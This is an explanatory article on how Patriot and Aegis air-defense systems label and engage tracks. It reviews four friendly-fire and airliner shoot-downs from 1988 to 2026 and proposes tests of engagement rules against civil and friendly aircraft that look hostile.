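# Testing automatic air-defense engagement rules against civil and friendly aircraft that look hostile

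## How an air-defense system decides to engage an aircraft

Air-defense systems find aircraft and missiles by radar, sort them by computer, and fire guided missiles at the ones that threaten a ship, a base or a city. The two best-documented systems are American. Patriot is a truck-mounted Army system that entered service in the mid-1980s, and Aegis is a Navy system carried on cruisers since 1983 and later also on destroyers. Both can sort the objects they detect by criteria that people entered beforehand, and both have a mode in which they fire at any object that meets the criteria unless a person stops them. That mode exists because some attacks leave very little time to respond. For example, a supersonic missile skimming the sea may come over the horizon less than a minute before it hits.

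The system applies the same criteria to airliners and friendly fighters as to hostile aircraft. An airliner in an emergency descent loses height fast, may leave its assigned route, and may fly toward a warship that lies between it and an airport. A friendly fighter returning with a failed transponder (the radio that replies to identification signals) gives no sign of which side it is on. Testers need to find flights like these before the system encounters them, so they need to know how it decides whether to engage.

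Armed forces keep most of the real parameters secret but have released a good deal about the logic. The fullest public account is the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for Patriot crews. Patriot has had several generations of new software since then, so the manual's details illustrate the kind of rule involved but are not a guide to today's settings.

### From radar echo to track

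Patriot's radar steers its beam electronically, without rotating, across a sector that planners assign in advance. The crew sets the lowest angle of the search after mapping the hills around the site. Once the radar has followed an object steadily for long enough, the software opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed, heading and altitude, and any replies it has sent.

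The firing battery then reports the track to its battalion command post, whose computer tries to match it with tracks from other batteries, neighboring battalions and the brigade above. If the computer finds a match, it attaches the object's identification history to the reported track. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong match would give one aircraft another aircraft's history.

Aegis similarly combines data from a ship's sensors. Its Command and Decision computers merge the data into one track file, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships. The U.S. Navy's official fact sheet, *AEGIS Weapon System*, lists the radar's capacity as more than 100 targets at once, which helps explain why the Navy wanted software to do part of the sorting.

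### What is it, and whose is it?

The system must now make two separate decisions about a track, and confusing them causes much of the trouble with harmless aircraft. Classification means deciding whether the track is an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery directly. Identification means deciding whether it is friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile.

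Classification depends heavily on how the object moves. In *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2*, Ash, Coard and colleagues (1996) planned tests of a 1990s Patriot upgrade. Its new software used flight-profile data to identify anti-radiation missiles and the aircraft that carry them. Such a profile amounts to a preset description of how an anti-radiation missile flies, and an aircraft can match it by accident.

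If the software misclassifies an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the crew may have authority to fire in self-defense without waiting for orders from above. The aircraft's failure to answer a friendly-aircraft signal will also look normal, because nobody expects a missile to answer one. A Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado in 2003 after this kind of misclassification.

The 1987 version of Patriot identifies aircraft by scoring them with points. The U.S. Army lists nine kinds of criteria. Most concern location: whether the aircraft came from airspace that planners had marked as friendly or hostile, whether it has entered a prohibited or restricted volume, and whether it is keeping to a safe-passage corridor. The others are a "pop-up" (a sudden appearance at low level), a minimum safe velocity, jamming, and the reply to an identification signal. The software adds points for behavior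 that fits a friendly criterion and subtracts them for behavior that fits a hostile one. Every few seconds, it totals the points and assigns the aircraft a label.

The crew or the battalion staff draw the volumes and choose which criteria count. The point values are secret, and the crew and staff cannot change them, but they can switch between three sets of values, one for peacetime, one for rising tension and one for war. Identical flights can therefore get different labels under different settings.

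This invented example shows how a harmless flight can be labeled hostile. Suppose a total of −50 or lower makes a track hostile, +30 or higher makes it an assumed friend, and anything in between leaves it unknown. A charter jet takes off from a country inside the hostile-origin volume (−30) and flies around a thunderstorm through a restricted volume (−25). If its transponder works, a valid civil reply earns +20, and the total of −35 leaves it unknown. If the transponder has failed, the jet loses the only points in its favor, and its total of −55 makes it hostile, even though the rule has no penalty for a missing reply.

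An operator or a higher headquarters can overrule the total by assigning a label by hand, and that label normally stands. The main exception is when the aircraft sends an encrypted military reply. The software then marks the track a "true friend", whatever label anyone had assigned before. Operators can remove the "true friend" label but cannot assign it.

### What a transponder reply proves

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or battery sends a coded radio pulse, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. The ship or battery can query in several modes, and replies in some modes are much stronger evidence of the aircraft's identity than replies in others.

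| Mode | Who uses it | What the reply carries | Can an outsider imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | Type of aircraft or mission | Yes |
| 2 | Military | Number of the individual aircraft | Yes |
| 3/A | Military and civil | The squawk, a four-digit code | Yes |
| C | Military and civil | Altitude | Yes |
| 4 | Military | An encrypted answer | Not without the current key |

(Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode, has been replacing Mode 4 in NATO forces.)

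Air traffic controllers assign the squawk, a four-digit code that the pilot enters. Each digit runs from 0 to 7, so there are 4,096 possible codes. Mode C sends the aircraft's own altimeter reading in steps of 100 feet, measured against a standard air pressure. The radar also calculates height from range and angle, so a track can have two different altitudes.

Three squawk codes have fixed meanings everywhere: 7500 for a hijack, 7600 for radio failure and 7700 for any other emergency. They are meant for air traffic controllers, who clear the way and call for help. The codes are not authenticated, so a hostile pilot can set them too. Exempting every aircraft that squawks an emergency could therefore let attackers avoid engagement, but ignoring the codes would discard evidence that an aircraft is about to behave strangely. In Patriot, an emergency reply raises an "IFF EMERGENCY" alert for an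 officer at the battalion command post, who can then weigh it.

According to the U.S. Army, when an aircraft that the software has labeled hostile or unknown gives a good Mode 3 reply, the ordinary civil reply, an officer may still have to change the label to friend by hand.

An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, but it may also be a friendly one with a broken transponder, last week's encryption key, or an antenna blocked by its wing in a turn. The fault can also lie in the equipment that sent the query. *FM 44-46*, another Army manual, describes an interrogator that connects to a weapon and reports its results through sounds, none of which means "hostile". A correct Mode 4 reply produces a signal for "positive friend". If none comes, the device tries Mode 3, and a reply there produces a long tone for "possible friend". A wrong answer or no answer produces a string of short beeps,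 which means that the identity is unknown. If the operator hears nothing, the device is faulty or unplugged.

Practice has not always been so careful. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that first warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises sending aircraft to look at the contact. If time is short and no correct reply comes, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A ship's crew under attack might understandably want such a rule, but it only settles how to act under uncertainty and does not make the missing reply evidence of anything. How much harm the rule does depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply, which was not rare for Patriot. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Pentagon task force found that the faults in IFF were well known,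 had appeared in many training exercises, and had not been corrected.

### From label to launch

Before engaging a track, even one labeled hostile, Patriot checks whether the track is eligible. Eligibility depends on a weapons control status that higher headquarters sets for the whole area or for particular volumes within it. Under "weapons hold", the system engages nothing automatically. Under "weapons tight", it may automatically engage hostile tracks. Under "weapons free", it may also automatically engage unknown tracks. It never automatically engages a track with any of the friendly labels. If nobody selects a status, the system defaults to "weapons tight".

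For the charter jet in the invented example, the weapons control status matters as much as the points. Under weapons tight, only the version with the dead transponder is eligible for engagement, but under weapons free both versions are, even if the jet meets no hostile criteria. A test result is therefore incomplete unless it includes the control status as well as the label.

Eligible tracks then go through threat assessment. The crew has already entered a list of defended assets, each with a position, a radius and a priority from 1 to 8. The software estimates whether the track could reach any of them and how long the battery can afford to wait:

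time to last launch = time for the target to reach the asset − flight time of the missile

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aircraft is 60 kilometers from an airfield and flying at 250 meters per second. It could reach the airfield in 240 seconds. If a missile needs 50 seconds to reach the aircraft, the crew has 190 seconds left to decide whether to fire. This calculation assumes that the aircraft will turn toward the airfield and attack it, so an airliner that is only passing by can also get a short time.

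The remaining tracks go into a queue, which the software reorders every second. It ranks them first by the priority of the threatened asset, then by the missile's flight time, and moves a track up within its priority group if it has less than 10 seconds to last launch. The software also uses each target's current speed and heading to predict where a missile launched now would meet it, and drops the track if that point is outside the battery's sector. The ranking doesn't include another identity check, so a harmless aircraft that was wrongly labeled is treated from here on like a real attacker.

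### Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot recommends targets in the order of the queue, and an operator has to press a switch to engage each one. In automatic mode, it engages them in that order by itself, while the operators watch and can intervene. The crew can set an "operator review time", which keeps a target on the display for a chosen interval before the system fires. One of the two operators in the battery's control van starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure that none of them are against friendly aircraft.

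Identification and engagement have separate switches, and the U.S. Army preferred to leave identification on automatic because software labels tracks faster and more consistently than people do. So even when engagement is semi-automatic, a person may be authorizing a shot based on a label that software assigned. How well crews catch wrong labels needs to be tested separately.

Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* that he once asked a systems engineer at the prime contractor where the automatic mode came from. The engineer replied that his company had adapted the logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Hawley offers no document to support this recollection, but the engineer's account fits what Hawley observed of the mode's behavior.

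Safeguard ran almost by itself after a person gave the initial go-ahead. Hawley considers that reasonable for a system built to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. No airliners fly there, and a false shot would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of every kind, where tracks are ambiguous and classification and identification errors are much more likely. Hawley calls the logic borrowed from Safeguard "brittle" in that setting, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. He adds that automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement in progress.

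According to Hawley, the Army's early guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews faced Iraq's Scud missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic, and the mode's reputation rose. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. The case for automation had come from ballistic missiles, which resemble little else in the sky.

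### Doctrine statements in Aegis

Aegis crews control their automation through doctrine statements, which are rules that make the system take a certain step when a track has certain properties. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, operators use these statements to manage the radar, Command and Decision, and weapons control programs. They can write and activate statements to suit the situation, so the rules in force may differ between ships, or on the same ship from one week to the next.

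Kahn and colleagues describe five kinds:

- IFF doctrine sends identification signals automatically to tracks within a chosen area.
- Identification doctrine labels tracks by location, speed, course and IFF reply.
- Drop-track doctrine removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter.
- Auto SM doctrine (the letters stand for Standard Missile) picks out threatening tracks and notifies the crew, who must then engage by hand.
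- Auto-Special doctrine fires at tracks that meet its conditions unless a person halts the engagement.

Only the last of these fires without a human order, but it uses the results of the others. Crews typically use identification doctrine to recognize airliners, whose speed, height and course are easy to predict. An airliner in trouble no longer flies predictably, so the rule that would have protected it may no longer apply.

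Kahn and colleagues equate Auto SM roughly with Patriot's semi-automatic mode and Auto-Special with its automatic one. They took their description of Patriot from the 1987 Army manual, so it does not independently confirm that manual. The Navy's general requirements include similar levels of automation. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of ships' combat systems, calls for separate descriptions of manual, semi-automatic and automatic ways of assigning a weapon to a threat. It also calls for an account of the "doctrine management function" that crews use to adjust and select automated reactions.

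Public sources describe the form of these rules but not their content. They do not show the speeds, ranges and altitudes in a real Auto-Special statement, which statements a ship runs at the same time, or what happens when two conflict. They also do not show whether a given statement makes any exception for civil airways or emergency squawks. An outsider can therefore work out how to test this type of rule, but not whether the Navy's current rules would pass.

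### Benign edge cases and two test questions

Hostile criteria are the preset conditions that make a system label a track as a threat. A benign edge case is a civil or friendly flight whose real behavior or data meets those criteria, or nearly does. An airliner in an emergency descent really is diving, whereas a fighter with a dead transponder may be flying an ordinary approach and look unusual only in the data. The definition includes flights that nearly meet the criteria because radar measurements contain errors, and a flight just short of a threshold can cross it on the next update.

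Testing a set of rules can include verification, which checks whether the software follows the rules as written, and validation, which checks whether the rules pick out only threats in real traffic.

Suppose the written rule gives track data x the label R(x), and the software gives it the label S(x). Verification succeeds if S(x) = R(x) for every possible x. Now let m(f) be the track data that the sensors produce for a real flight f. Validation succeeds if R(m(f)) is "hostile" only when f is hostile. Verification compares the software only with the written rule, so a team could complete it without knowing anything about real aircraft.

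For the charter jet with the failed transponder, the software subtracts 30 and then 25, arrives at −55 and labels the jet hostile. It applies the rule correctly, so a verification test that expects "hostile" at −55 passes. The rule itself is wrong. It treats origin and location as signs of hostility, and only a transponder reply would have kept this jet above the hostile threshold, but a harmless flight can have the wrong origin, the wrong location and a dead transponder all at once. More verification cannot reveal this error, because the expected answers come from the same rule.

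Validation is harder because testers have to supply the flights and the truth about each one. They also have to check both that the rule labels threats as hostile and that it labels nothing else hostile, since a rule that never labeled anything hostile would pass the second check but be useless for defense. The Army's published plans include a measure that can cover both kinds of mistake. For the 1996 trials, Ash and colleagues made the proportion of targets "correctly evaluated" one of the main measures of Patriot's performance, with separate scores for ballistic missiles and for everything else. The public version leaves secret numbers in the performance requirements blank. If the test scenarios don't include a diverted charter jet with a dead transponder, a system that would shoot one down can still score 100 percent.

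## Shoot-downs that show what must be tested

Testers can draw on real flights from four shoot-downs: a British strike aircraft over Kuwait in 2003, an Iranian airliner in 1988, an American carrier jet over the Red Sea in 2024, and three American fighters over Kuwait in 2026. Investigators tend to list many causes, from faulty radios to poor training, but a tester needs to know at which step, from the aircraft itself to the missile launch, the error arose.

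If a civil or friendly aircraft was shot down because it met the hostile criteria, the rule is at fault, and testers can find the problem by running realistic flights against it. If the system had wrong or incomplete data about the aircraft, even a good rule could mislabel it, so the tests have to include broken equipment. If the data were right but people misread them or trusted a colleague's mistaken report, testing the software alone will not reveal the problem. A single shoot-down can have more than one of these causes.

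### Tornado ZG710, March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile hit the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. (British documents give the date as 22 March because they don't use local time.) The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry, which had the flight recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

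The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. Its pilot had just begun to descend toward Ali Al Salem air base, following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

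Patriot recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because the people who set them had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board thought that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Nothing in the summary suggests that the software departed from its criteria, so it would probably have passed a verification test.

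Broad criteria can be justified because a battery that fails to recognize an anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and crew, and criteria based on Iraq's known missiles would be only as good as the intelligence about them. But with broad criteria, a battery needs other evidence to tell missiles from aircraft, which in this case was the IFF reply. The Board concluded that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Caplin (2004), the junior defense minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said one cause was that the rules of engagement could not reliably protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

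#### Why no reply came

The ground crew tested the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, and it passed. Procedures required them to check only Mode 4. An RAF Rapier missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft also reported no fault. However, the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any query during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the Board ruled out the possibility that he had turned the system off.

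The most likely explanation, according to the Ministry of Defence, was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. A test scenario in which the pilot notices a dead transponder and follows the procedure would have missed the dangerous case, in which the crew fly an ordinary return because they believe the transponder works.

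All coalition aircraft in the campaign also used Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The Board thought this might have made it harder to get the codes.

The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor because they made the accident more likely. How much more likely depends on the fault in the Tornado, which the summary doesn't establish. Mode 1 codes could have helped only if Mode 1 was still working, so they would have made no difference if a power failure had silenced the whole transponder. To find out when the codes change the result, testers could repeat the same descent with a transponder that works fully, one that has lost only Mode 4, and one that is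 dead, each with and without the codes loaded.

The battery also had no data link of its own, which cut the crew off from the wider air picture, including the identification histories held at battalion. The Board considered that a crew with a better picture would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working. A test with every network link in place would therefore have given the crew information they didn't have on the night.

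#### How much time the crew had

The Board said that the crew had about one minute to decide. Other published accounts give less than ten seconds, or about three minutes from classification to impact. The three-minute figure includes the missile's flight, so it doesn't mean the crew had longer to decide. The one-minute and ten-second figures are harder to reconcile because the Board didn't state in its summary when the minute began. A count from the first symbol on the display would be longer than one from the end of the IFF check. Testers can avoid this confusion by logging separate times for the first classification, the appearance of the symbol, the IFF result, the decision, the launch, and the impact.

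Whatever the exact time, the Board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early, and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms.

Waiting before firing can prevent an attack on a friendly aircraft, but it leaves less time to stop a real missile. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule classifies a track as an anti-radiation missile if it flies toward the battery, loses more than 20 meters of height per second, and gives no IFF reply. A returning friendly jet with a dead transponder descends at 25 meters per second for 40 seconds and then levels off, so it meets the rule only during the descent. A crew that fires after 15 seconds shoots at the jet, while a crew that waits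 45 seconds sees the label disappear. But a real missile that starts 40 kilometers away and flies at 700 meters per second arrives in about 57 seconds, so a crew that waits 45 seconds has only about 12 seconds left to launch an interceptor and hit it.

So a test of this rule has to record how long a false label lasts as well as whether it appears. A simple tally would count a two-second false label and a 40-second one as one misclassification each, but the longer one is much more likely to get someone killed.

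The automated system misclassified the aircraft, and people then acted on that classification. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile and had time to decide, which does not fit the system firing by itself. A Patriot also shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 less than two weeks later, in April 2003.

The Board and the commander who reviewed its work made recommendations largely about the British side, including an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Those measures would make Tornados fail to respond to IFF less often, but preventing a Patriot from classifying an unresponsive Tornado as a missile depended on changes to the American criteria and rules.

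### Iran Air 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. In this case, the important data in the ship's computer were correct. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, and his report appeared the following month. His team could compare the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded.

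The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The airport served both civil and military aircraft, and the ship's crew had received warnings that Iranian F-14 fighters were operating from there. The flight was 27 minutes late, and a crew member who checked a list of scheduled flights found no match.

Two errors then turned an unidentified aircraft into an attacking F-14:

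| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A Mode 3 reply with the code 6760, consistent with a civil flight | A Mode 2 reply, which only military aircraft use, with a code that the crew associated with F-14s |
| Height | A steady climb from take-off until the missiles hit | A descent toward the ship |

Fogarty's team thought the false code probably came from a military aircraft at the Bandar Abbas airfield. An operator had set a separate IFF control to query the area around Bandar Abbas and did not move that area to follow the airliner as it flew away. The operator would then have attributed the military aircraft's reply to the airliner. Aegis's own record of the airliner contained no Mode 2 reply.

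The reported descent is harder to explain. When the ship fired, the airliner was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on others to read it from smaller displays and call out the trend. The investigators thought stress and expectation had probably distorted what some of the crew saw. Once those crew members believed the track was an F-14, they fitted new information to that belief.

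The captain was right that the aircraft had come from an airfield with fighters, was flying toward his ship, and had not answered repeated radio warnings. An airliner on that route could easily do all three. The reported code and descent made the aircraft seem much more threatening, but both reports were wrong. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

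The captain of the Vincennes, rather than an automatic system, decided to fire. He made the decision a little under four minutes after learning of the possible threat. He told his superior what he intended, waited while the aircraft came closer, and then turned the key that authorized the launch. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

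That finding means a software test alone would have missed the problem. If testers had fed the airliner's exact radar and transponder signals into the ship's computers, they would have seen a climbing track with a civil code and recorded a pass. To expose the problem, they would have had to put a crew in front of the displays during a simulated surface battle, introduce a false report into the crew's conversation, and see whether anyone checked it against the data.

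The equipment "worked as designed," but the design had flaws. It allowed an operator to query one place while discussing an aircraft in another, and it kept the altitude off the captain's main screen. A display can present correct data in a form that makes mistakes likely under pressure. Testers should count that as a finding about the system, not only about its users.

### The Red Sea, December 2024

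In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The other passed about one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier's group.

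The Navy released its investigation a year later, with large parts blacked out. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the ship's crew had tagged the jets as "unknown" when they should have been "friendly". Because "unknown" does not mean hostile, there must have been a further step in which the tracks were classified as cruise missiles. The public accounts do not show which speeds, heights or preset conditions were used in that step, or whether the jets met any written criterion for being declared hostile.

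TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent identification friend or foe (IFF) faults on the ship. The display sometimes showed old replies or left out Mode 5 replies, and the system sometimes failed to match IFF replies with the radar data that the ships share. The ship had also repeatedly lost Link 16, the radio network through which friendly aircraft report their own positions.

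The crew's other sources of information were also impaired. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar on the E-2D, an early-warning aircraft overhead, also had problems. The shift had changed in the ship's combat information center, where the crew track and engage targets, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction.

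An intermittent fault of this kind can be worse than a complete failure. If the IFF display still shows replies from some aircraft, operators may reasonably take a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile, whereas if the display goes blank, they know that a missing reply means nothing. A test that only switches off the IFF would miss much of this danger. Testers need to reproduce late, missing and mismatched replies without telling the crew, while the equipment appears to work.

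The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives inconsistent accounts of the event. It says that no mechanical failures contributed, but also that an IFF malfunction was among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. The investigators' own words better support the second account. In a passage quoted by TWZ, they list the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 position data among the circumstances that made the decision to fire wrong.

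Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that, despite the bad data, investigators found people across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the shots. Some of that information was on other screens. A legal officer on the carrier group's staff saw friendly tracks where others had reported a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio for the ship to stop shooting. In the almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

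The crew had little practice with the aircraft they were supposed to protect. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. Its crew had not helped plan that night's strikes on Yemen, and members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Many of them thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and that belief alone could make an unknown incoming track look like a missile.

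As far as the public record shows, a person decided to fire. The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and none of the published accounts mentions an automatic mode. The redacted passages may describe the settings in use, but the finding would make little sense if Aegis had launched the missiles without his order. Automation may still have contributed earlier, through the labels. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators criticized the crew for trusting the ship's information too much.

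Despite the emphasis on the captain, testers have reason not to treat the loss as one crew's failure. A Navy officer who briefed reporters said the IFF problem had turned out to affect more than cruisers and existed "across the board", and that the Navy was working with its contractors to fix the software. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies. Retraining the Gettysburg's crew would not have removed a software fault from other ships. A test that connected several ships' computers and had them share tracks while aircraft came and went could have found the fault before a deployment, although the public record doesn't show which tests the Navy had already run.

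### Kuwait, March 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran that had begun two days earlier. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the American command for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It did not name a weapon.

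That phrase could refer to a ground battery or to a fighter on patrol, and early reports differed. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. A day after the shoot-downs, Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The newspaper had three sources familiar with initial reports of the incident. Rogoway could not confirm the story but thought the physical evidence fitted it. One F-15E had lost its tail fins and came down burning, and everyone survived, which suggested small warheads striking from behind rather than the heavier missiles of most ground systems.

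AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relayed a similar account from *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, whose sources believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) was presenting the fighter's role as fact. But a month later, Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, still called that claim uncorroborated. The Iranian pilots in his title, who had an obvious interest in claiming credit, said on state television that their low-level raid on an American base had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting.

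Official wording has not become more specific. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), in a version updated in or after September, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire and cites CENTCOM's March statement. The service works from open sources, so its list adds no independent evidence about the weapon. In December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) again attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses.

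The better-supported explanation is that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es, but neither government appears to have confirmed it. No public evidence shows that an automatic engagement mode played any part. If a fighter pilot fired, a ground battery's mode would not explain the launch, although a wrong label from a ground radar or a controller could still have misled the pilot. Nobody has published the F-15Es' transponder replies, the tracks Kuwaiti controllers saw, or the orders the pilot received, so citing this case as a failure of automation is guesswork.

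Friendly jets crossed an ally's airspace while that ally was defending it against drones and aircraft, and the two forces may not have had the same data. Testers could still combine those conditions in a test without claiming to reconstruct the event.

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Toropin reports that the Pentagon has decided to replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone compiling cases from official records will have to search for both terms.

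### The tests that these cases call for

The tests in this table are proposals based on the public findings. They are not tests that the armed forces are known to have run.

| Case | Condition met | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado ZG710, 2003 | The descent matched a broad missile profile, and no IFF reply came | Run normal return flights against the classification criteria with a silently failed transponder, no Mode 1 codes and no battalion data link; record how long any false label lasts |
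| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The aircraft left a shared military airfield, approached the ship and ignored warnings; the reported military code and descent were false | Show a trained crew a climbing airliner during a simulated surface battle, introduce a false report, and see whether they check it |
| Red Sea, 2024 | Unknown tracks approached during a missile threat; no public source shows that they met a preset hostile rule | Bring friendly jets back during a simulated attack, with intermittent IFF and Link 16 faults and a new watch that does not know about them |
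| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | No specific test can be named until the cause is known; a general one would send allied jets through airspace under drone attack, with incomplete data sharing |

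## Writing the engagement rules in a form that can be tested

Whether a Patriot battery fires depends on its software, the settings that the battalion and crew enter, and the orders given to the people at the consoles. Before testers can run a simulated Tornado or airliner against a system's hostile criteria, they have to combine the rules from all three into one statement that gives a definite result for every possible track. The armed forces have published little about how they do this, so the methods an outsider can describe come mostly from software engineering.

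### Collecting the pieces

In the 1987 version of Patriot, the software contained the point values and the order of the checks. Battalion staff entered the data that all the batteries shared, such as defended assets, weapons control areas and identification criteria, and each battery added details of its own site. The command post normally sent the shared data over a data link. If the command post was not online, battery operators typed in the data while coordinating by voice, so two batteries could have different rules. The U.S. Army warned that this could cause numerous identification conflicts. The command post could retrieve and compare the batteries' data. Testers need the same record because the crew's entries are part of the rule.

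They also need to know when each setting changed. During a battle, a crew could switch corridors and volumes on or off, choose another set of point values, and add or remove jamming and "pop-ups" as hostile criteria.

Rules of engagement are harder to collect because they are orders to people. The Department of the Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) says that commanders must define them clearly for enemy aircraft and distribute them widely, but that they are less critical for missiles. *Autonomy in weapon systems*, a U.S. Defense Department directive, requires people who use such weapons to follow the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules. Rules of engagement can forbid a shot that the software would take, or allow one that it would not.

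Testers need to know which instruction takes precedence when two conflict. In Patriot, a label assigned by hand normally stands. Encrypted replies are one exception. Another occurs when a battery operator labels a track "unknown", which makes the software discard the old label and calculate a new one. An operator who chooses "unknown" as a cautious label for a puzzling airliner could therefore see it labeled hostile again. Just before launch, the software also requests a last IFF check, and it stops the launch if someone has ordered a hold or the track now has a friendly label.

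### An invented example rule

The example rule below is invented, and its numbers do not come from any real system. In automatic mode, the system engages a track if all six conditions are true:

1. The track gives no valid military IFF reply.
2. It flies faster than 350 knots.
3. It heads within 20 degrees of the defended site.
4. It is less than 40 nautical miles from the site.
5. Its altitude changes by more than 3,000 feet a minute, up or down.
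6. It is outside every published air corridor.

A programmer could not implement this wording without asking more questions, even though it looks precise. For example, the second condition does not specify airspeed or ground speed. An aircraft flying at 300 knots through the air with a 60-knot tailwind covers the ground at 360 knots, so whether it meets the condition can depend on which speed the author meant. Radar measures movement over the ground, so the example rule uses ground speed and the direction of travel over the ground.

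"Valid" also needs a definition. NATO's *AJP-3.3.5*, a publication on airspace control, makes Mode 5 the standard for aircraft entering a theater of operations. If a rule accepts only Mode 5, an allied aircraft that still uses Mode 4 gives no valid reply, even if its transponder works. The example rule accepts either encrypted mode.

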